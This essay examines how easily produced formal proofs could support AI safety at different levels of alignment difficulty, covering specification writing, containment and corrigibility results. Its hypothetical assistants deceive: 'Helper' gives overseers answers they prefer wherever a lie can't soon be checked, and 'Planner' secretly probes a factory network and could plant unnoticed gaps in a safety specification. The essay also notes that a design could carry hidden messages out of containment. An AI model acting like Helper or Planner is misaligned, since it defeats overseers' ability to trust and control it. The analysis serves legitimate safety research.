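If alignment is easy, the AI that drafts specifications is honest but fallible. Reviewers have to check for mistakes but not for deliberate deception, and a second model can help them. This kind of verification already works for small programs, so it will help in time wherever someone is willing to use it.

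Stronger guarantees might be useful even here. Transformer reports Stuart Russell's view that companies "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. A proof could establish a risk that low only if its world model were equally accurate, so for most uses, making proofs easier to produce isn't enough to meet Russell's standard.

### Intermediate worlds: who writes the specification

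At levels 4 to 7, AI systems learn to deceive the people who rate them, and developers need better oversight. Miranda proposes that people check the statement and leave the proof to the kernel. He presents this as a kind of scalable oversight, the technique Martin places at level 4. Miranda thought this had become more urgent in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry with a construction he admits he doesn't understand well enough to comment on. Informal expert review won't keep up with arguments like that.

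Proofs that are easy to produce also improve training. Dalrymple points out in ARIA's interview that a trusted kernel is much harder to fool than a set of test cases, because a proof has to cover every case. A sound kernel also can't reward a flattering mistake, as human raters can. But the feedback covers only what people have specified, and a model that learns to reason carefully in Lean may not be as careful in conversation.

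*How difficult is AI alignment* describes Helper, an imaginary assistant that answers truthfully whenever people could soon catch it in a lie. When a user asks whether a new economic policy will raise the deficit, Helper gives the answer its overseers would prefer, because nobody can check until much later. If someone asked Helper for a Lean proof, the proof would have to be right, since checking it takes minutes. But if someone asked for a world model of an epidemic, the mistakes might not show for years. Helper is therefore unreliable on world models, which require more trust than proofs do.

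A level 6 system is worse. The article's example, Planner, draws up excellent factory schedules while secretly studying the factory's network and waiting to act until it is certain of success. If Planner wrote a safety specification, it could leave a gap that no reviewer would notice, then wait years before using it.

So in intermediate worlds, people need some other reason to trust whoever writes the specification and the world model. One of the article's authors, replying to a comment, says that what counts in automated alignment research is how hard it is to align the AI that does the automating. The same rule applies here. Suppose the strongest systems are at level 7, but a weaker model that ordinary feedback can align can write a good specification for their output. Developers would then face a level 3 problem instead of a level 7 one. They gain nothing if only a system as capable as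 Planner can foresee what Planner might do.

A weaker model may be able to write the specification, because a rule often takes less insight to write than to follow well. Dalrymple and colleagues add that designers can sometimes specify the whole system when they can't specify its parts. For example, they can state that a car must not hit anything without a formal rule for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. But Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a rule that tracks harm well under normal conditions may fail once a strong planner searches for ways around it. More capable systems therefore need more accurate specifications, which limits how much weaker the model writing them can be.

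The weaker author has the best chance when the rule concerns access and resources, as with the software that contains a dangerous system during experiments. Level 7 calls for such experiments, so this help matters. Verified containment is mainly a software problem and could be ready within a few years. It would not block every route out, because an engineering design can satisfy all its rules and still carry a hidden message in details the rules leave open.

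A guarantee about advice, persuasion or long-term plans needs a specification that distinguishes changing someone's mind with good reasons from manipulating them. Writing that specification takes much of the understanding of human values that alignment requires. Help with these guarantees would probably come too late on either of METR's trends.

### Hard worlds: theorems nobody can state yet

Level 8 needs a theory of how AI systems generalise, worked out before the dangerous ones exist. AI theorem provers seem ideal for that work, and *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* urged researchers to prepare lists of 100 to 1,000 questions each. After a few weeks of learning Lean, the undergraduate who wrote it found that nobody had formalized most of the objects such questions would mention, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria (stable outcomes in game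 theory). The student tried to formalize them, but the work soon became too much for one person.

AI has since made that obstacle much smaller, because agents can now formalize known mathematics in bulk. In the 2026 forum discussion *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a mathematician also announced a public question bank of open problems in AI safety, based on more than 100 pages that Claude and GPT had generated.

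The remaining obstacle is the lack of agreed concepts. A participant in the same discussion considers many of the problems either ill-defined or intractable. One example is the counterlogical, a claim about what would follow if some mathematical falsehood were true. An AI system that reasons about its own program may need such claims to work out what would happen if the program gave an output other than the one it must give. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a falsehood, so a prover can "prove" every answer and offers no guidance. People first have to decide which properties a sensible answer would have, which the participant regards as philosophical work. Another participant calls alignment more a conceptual problem than a mathematical one.

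Better provers also can't remove limits that have been mathematically proved. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* summarises two papers for a 2026 conference. One proves lower bounds on how hard alignment is, even under the best conditions. The other formally places corrigibility (roughly, an AI system letting people correct it or switch it off) among the few safety targets that remain tractable. Such results are useful if alignment is hard, because researchers can use them to decide which guarantees to stop looking for. AI provers could produce more impossibility proofs, which might also be the clearest evidence that alignment is hard.

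At level 9, where deep learning itself is the problem, the hope is to replace neural networks with verified code. At level 10, proofs can only help people stop AI development.

The conditions on the AI that writes specifications are strictest here. *How difficult is AI alignment* describes a "first critical try", in which a new system differs so much from its predecessors that their good behaviour doesn't predict its own, and a mistake may be irreversible. Weaker models would have to write, on the first attempt, a specification and a world model that hold against a planner unlike any before it. They would also have to finish before a jump in ability whose date nobody can foresee. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks trouble is especially likely when systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful. If he is right, the work would have to be finished before that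 point, while the AI systems helping with it are still weaker than the people they help.

### The case for a wider range, and the case against

The best argument that cheaper proofs help at more levels of alignment difficulty than before is that people need some AI system to do work that reduces the danger from the others, rather than an aligned superintelligence for its own sake. *How difficult is AI alignment* calls such work high-impact tasks, and its first example is making a computer system secure against any attacker, quickly and cheaply. If the product is verified software and people trust the specification, they can accept it from an AI system they don't trust. The task may then still be possible even if alignment fails at level 7 or 8.

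An older proposal, *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, extends this to other fields. It describes a hypothetical AI system that is strong in computer science and produces only machine-readable proofs, and it suggests uses in finance, nuclear energy and materials science. According to the proposal, almost nobody looks for these uses, partly because finding them takes deep knowledge of both mathematics and the field. Tegmark makes the boldest claim, a conjecture that more intelligent networks can express more of what they have learned as code. If this is true, the approach would become more effective as alignment becomes harder, and it would help even well into the hard worlds.

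Skeptics can accept every result about provers and still argue that verified software would be enough mainly in worlds that were already fairly safe. *How difficult is AI alignment* observes that people who think alignment is hard usually also think the necessary tasks are hard. Someone who expects other developers to release dangerous systems soon will want protection stronger than better cybersecurity, such as self-replicating nanotechnology that people can safely control. Tasks like that need world models nobody has.

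Some participants in *mathematicians are feeling the doom* consider the problems ill-defined and also say that difficulty with proofs was never what delayed progress on them. *prediction on mathematics and ai* isn't about guaranteed-safe AI, but it argues that AI good enough to finish the theory would arrive only shortly before AI that makes the theory urgent.

The case for a wider range is convincing for levels 4 to 7, where the task has a short specification that people can read. At levels 8 and 9 the case rests mostly on Tegmark's untested conjecture. Easier proofs have removed one obstacle to work on those levels, but missing concepts and lack of time were always larger obstacles.

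The value of easier proofs depends on how hard alignment is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, which lies between the steam engine and P versus NP on Chris Olah's scale, and that little evidence rules this out. Someone who agrees gives a lot of weight to intermediate difficulty, where easier proofs help most. Other researchers, who expect alignment to be either easy or close to impossible, should value them less, because proofs mainly improve security if alignment is easy and solve little if it is close to impossible.

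The case for proofs at intermediate levels of alignment difficulty assumes that a weaker, trusted model can write specifications that keep a stronger model's outputs safe. An experiment could test this. The weaker model would write the specification for a task, a much stronger one would search for harmful outputs that still satisfy it, and people would judge whether the outputs it found were harmful. Repeating this with larger differences in capability would show how large the gap can get before the specifications stop preventing harm.
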